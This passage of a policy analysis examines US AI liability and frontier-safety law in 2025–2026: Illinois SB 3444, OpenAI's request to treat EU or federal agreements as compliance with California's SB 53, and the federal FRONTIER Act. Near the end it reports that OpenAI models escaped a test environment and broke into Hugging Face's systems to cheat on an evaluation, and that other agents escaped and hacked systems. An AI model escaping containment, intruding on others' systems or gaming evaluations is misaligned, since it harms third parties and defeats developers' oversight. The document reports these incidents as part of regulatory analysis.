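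Liability scholars were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically holds a company liable even if it was not at fault, so protecting everyone who was not reckless sets a very low standard. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Ordinary liability also has a weakness at this scale, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks realistically. The nuclear industry's insurance pools paid roughly $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, PPC Land reported. SB 3444 would not require developers to contribute to any such pool.

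Cunningham conceded in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Senate extended the bill's deadline several times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 without passing it, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

Governor JB Pritzker instead signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which is similar in most ways to laws in California and New York, according to the Daily Herald. It adds yearly outside audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The audits partly address Justin Bullock's concern about unaudited documents. Injured people cannot sue under the act, but that alone does not prevent an ordinary negligence claim.

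### Federal proposals in 2026

Most of the main federal proposals of 2026 would extend developers' liability. The clearest exception is the White House's March 20 legislative framework, which asks Congress to stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully. Proskauer describes this as something like a liability shield, though short of full immunity because states could still enforce many general laws. Like Ball's protection, the framework's protection concerns misuse by others, so it would probably not help the developer in the tumor case.

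Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, released two days earlier, would do nearly the opposite of the RISE Act. It would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims over AI systems that cause harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg. A hospital that substantially modified a product would count as a developer and face more claims, whereas the same modification might make it immune under the RISE Act. Blackburn's draft would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, so a software company could not use its license to avoid responsibility as HeartWise did.

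The effect of the Senate's duty-of-care proposal is harder to predict. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would owe that duty to the government, and it would not necessarily let injured people sue. The negotiators also wanted to block states from enforcing some of their own laws on AI risks, which could remove existing claims if those laws included injury law. They had published no text by September 14, according to Stan.

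Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would extend liability. Wu reported in October that the draft is meant to clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a related bill that would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

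By then, some of President Trump's allies were also arguing for liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might be too weak and that courts had few precedents for deciding whether developers or users should pay. The RISE Act would settle part of that question in developers' favor and would remove some of the lawsuits that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on.

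## Should joining a federal or EU framework count as complying with California law?

In a letter to Governor Newsom on August 11, 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed that, to count as complying with California law, a developer could "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" (the EU Code of Practice) or "enter into a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". California's legislature was then considering SB 53, a bill to make frontier developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. The letter does not name the bill, but its request was broad enough to cover it.

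Under Lehane's wording, a developer would qualify just by joining. If it signed the code in August and skipped a promised safety test in October, California would still have to treat it as compliant. Lehane may have assumed that signatories would keep their promises, and California could have made keeping them a condition, but the letter does not suggest this.

Either step would also be enough on its own, so a company could ignore the European code and qualify through a federal agreement that covered only a few kinds of tests. OpenAI's commitment to CAISI was to evaluate its models' "national security-related capabilities".

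### OpenAI's reasons

In the letter, Lehane's main reason was that the EU code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". This is largely true. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found four measures that recur in state bills and international rules, including a regularly updated safety framework. Writing the same plan three times costs a company money without making anyone safer. But California could solve that problem by accepting a plan written for Europe, while still checking that the company followed it.

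Lehane also argued that national bodies can do testing "that a state simply cannot do", because some of it requires sensitive information and national security expertise. Even *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique by nomadsvagabonds, agreed that California should not test models against classified biological threats. But California does not need to run such tests to enforce SB 53, which required companies to disclose their own safety work.

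The letter's other two arguments are weaker. Lehane asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear, but the state could do that without also excusing large companies that had joined a federal or EU framework. On August 29, a committee of the State Assembly raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for outside audits, which would not have started until 2030. Lehane also argued that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and benefit if inconsistent rules slowed their American competitors. But Chinese companies are no more likely to sign an agreement with CAISI. The burden on American companies was also limited, since the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

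OpenAI had made a bigger request five months earlier. In its March 2025 proposals for President Trump's AI action plan, it urged the federal government to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). The critic nomadsvagabonds described that proposal as an earlier attempt to trade voluntary commitments for preemption. In July the Senate voted down the moratorium on state AI laws, so preemption looked unlikely for the time being. If California had agreed to Lehane's request, OpenAI would have gained some of the same relief there without an act of Congress.

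### What each framework requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

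Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. No comparable law backs a CAISI agreement.

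| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding | It is voluntary |
| What must be public? | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Less than under SB 53; the code treats much public disclosure as optional | Test results need not be public |
| Who enforces it? | California's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The Commission enforces the AI Act, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | CAISI has no regulatory power |
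| Can a company leave? | No, though it can rewrite its own safety framework | It can leave the code, but not the AI Act while it sells in the EU | Probably, since it joined voluntarily |

The European route would have given California more in return than the federal one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $300 million, far more than California can impose for a single violation. But the European Commission's job is to protect people in Europe. If a developer released a model in California but not in Europe, the Commission might have no authority over it, even though California would already have agreed to treat the developer as compliant.

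The federal route would have left a much larger gap. An agreement to test models for national security risks would not have required a company to publish its safety plan, report incidents to California or protect whistleblowers. A company that later withdrew from the agreement might still have kept its compliant status, because Lehane asked only that companies "enter into" one.

### Harmonization or substitution

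OpenAI called its proposal harmonization, but the critic nomadsvagabonds called it substitution and used enforcement to distinguish the two. Governments harmonize their rules when they align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork but each keeps the power to enforce its own law. They substitute one set of rules for another when complying with the first automatically counts as complying with the second.

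By that definition, OpenAI was asking for substitution. *The Safe Harbor Trap* makes the request sound stricter than it was by quoting a sentence about recognizing "compliance" with other frameworks. That sentence does not appear in the letter, in which Lehane asked California to accept less than compliance. The critic also overstated the result by calling it "legal immunity", since injured people could still have sued.

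In one sentence of the letter, Lehane came closer to harmonization by proposing "integrating the provisions" of the code and of CAISI agreements into a way of complying with state law. California could have copied those provisions into its own statute and let the attorney general enforce them. But the letter's main request preserves no role for the attorney general.

OpenAI had a better case that the federal government should regulate frontier AI in the long run. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) argues that the federal government has far more expertise and regulatory capacity than any state, and that it will need years to develop more. Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more detail. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB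 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, and quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

So California would have given up a fairly weak law. That would have been reasonable in exchange for a strong federal law, but in August 2025 the federal government was offering only voluntary testing.

### What California enacted

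SB 53 contains a much narrower version of what Lehane wanted. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and aim to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require any report to California.

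Suppose a federal agency required developers to report such incidents within ten days, where California generally allows 15. If the office designated the federal rule, a developer could declare that it would follow that rule instead of California's. It would count as complying with the state's reporting section as long as it met the federal standard. If it missed the ten-day deadline, it would also violate California law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty if it were a large developer.

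This clause is narrower than OpenAI's request. It covers incident reporting, but not the duties to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about it. The EU code does not qualify because it is not federal. A private agreement with CAISI probably doesn't either, because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document. Most importantly, the developer has to meet the federal standard, not just sign up to it.

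It is unclear whether the office has designated any standard. Congress has not passed a reporting law for frontier AI, so the office can choose only from existing regulations and guidance.

Other parts of SB 53 reduce duplication without giving up enforcement. A developer can put the required information about a new model in a model card it already publishes. The developer's safety framework must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, so the developer can build on its work for the EU code. The state's technology department must consider federal definitions when it recommends updates to the law. SB 53 also overrides newer city and county rules on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, so developers do not face different local rules within California.

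### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Chief executive Sam Altman had said it was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra protection against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

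OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of a model's autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

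The Midas Project's allegation remains unproven, but even if it was true, Lehane's proposal would have prevented the attorney general from penalizing OpenAI under SB 53. OpenAI had signed the EU code and was working with CAISI, so it would have counted as compliant on the day it released the model. Nobody else could have stepped in, because CAISI is not a regulator and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for another six months.

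The loss would have been limited, though, because SB 53 largely lets a developer choose its own promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. OpenAI could have rewritten the disputed passage before the release, as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

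### OpenAI's new position

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On August 21, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before.

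The company proposed two changes. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. They would also have to improve their cybersecurity so that models could not get around internal controls.

The first change would address a weakness in SB 53. The law treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was reported hurt in the Hugging Face break-in. Developers also have to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in met neither test.

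OpenAI still wants harmonization, but it now wants states to achieve it by passing similar laws. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls this "reverse federalism" and suggests that states could, in practice, create a national standard by copying one another. The company wrote in its August post that "harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place" (quoted in Willing, 2026, *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*). It also continued to argue that highly technical decisions about national security belong with federal authorities, which is consistent with Lehane's letter.

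Even so, OpenAI's support for stricter, binding state rules is a substantial change from 2025. The company also had commercial reasons for it. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expensive new requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought they might also be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it argued that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

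The break-in also tested the European side of Lehane's proposal. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation would show that a company that signs the EU code can still be investigated by a regulator with the power to fine it.

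But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, Europe cannot act on the kind of incident that led OpenAI to ask for stricter rules. SB 53 explicitly covers risks from models that a company uses internally, including models that get around the company's oversight. Under Lehane's proposal, California would have given up that coverage in exchange for a code based on a law that might not apply to such testing.

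### Replacing state law with federal duties

Members of Congress have since proposed a trade that would give the public more. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In exchange, frontier developers would have federal duties similar to those in SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Large developers would also have to hire federally licensed auditors to check whether they comply and whether their safety measures are adequate.

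The bipartisan AI draft would replace state law, as Lehane's proposal would have done, but a company could not comply just by signing an agreement. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. CAISI would become a regulator with $100 million in authorized annual funding, though its authority would end after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

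Charlie Bullock considered this the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought the draft would do more harm than good as written because it displaced too many state laws. He expected courts to block any state law that companies could follow only by changing how they develop models, including parts of Texas's AI act and possibly some laws on children's use of chatbots. He would have accepted a bill that replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk.

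Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction on July 23, when they introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would displace state rules for developers on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. Ordinary injury lawsuits and SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive. The bill would also count any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, so it would cover the Hugging Face break-in more clearly than California's law does.

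However, under the new bill, California could lose the power to enforce its own requirements before the federal ones begin. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks and hire auditors, but the bill sets no such delay for preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the market for independent safety assessments would take years to set up. It also objected that the bill no longer included the three-year limit on preemption, so states would lose these powers permanently.

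California might be able to argue that the bill doesn't stop it from enforcing SB 53, because the bill forbids states to enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and SB 53's obligations already exist. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names SB 53 as one of the laws the clause is aimed at, and a court might give "new" little weight.

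The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Like the RISE Act, the bill will lapse at the end of this Congress unless it passes first.
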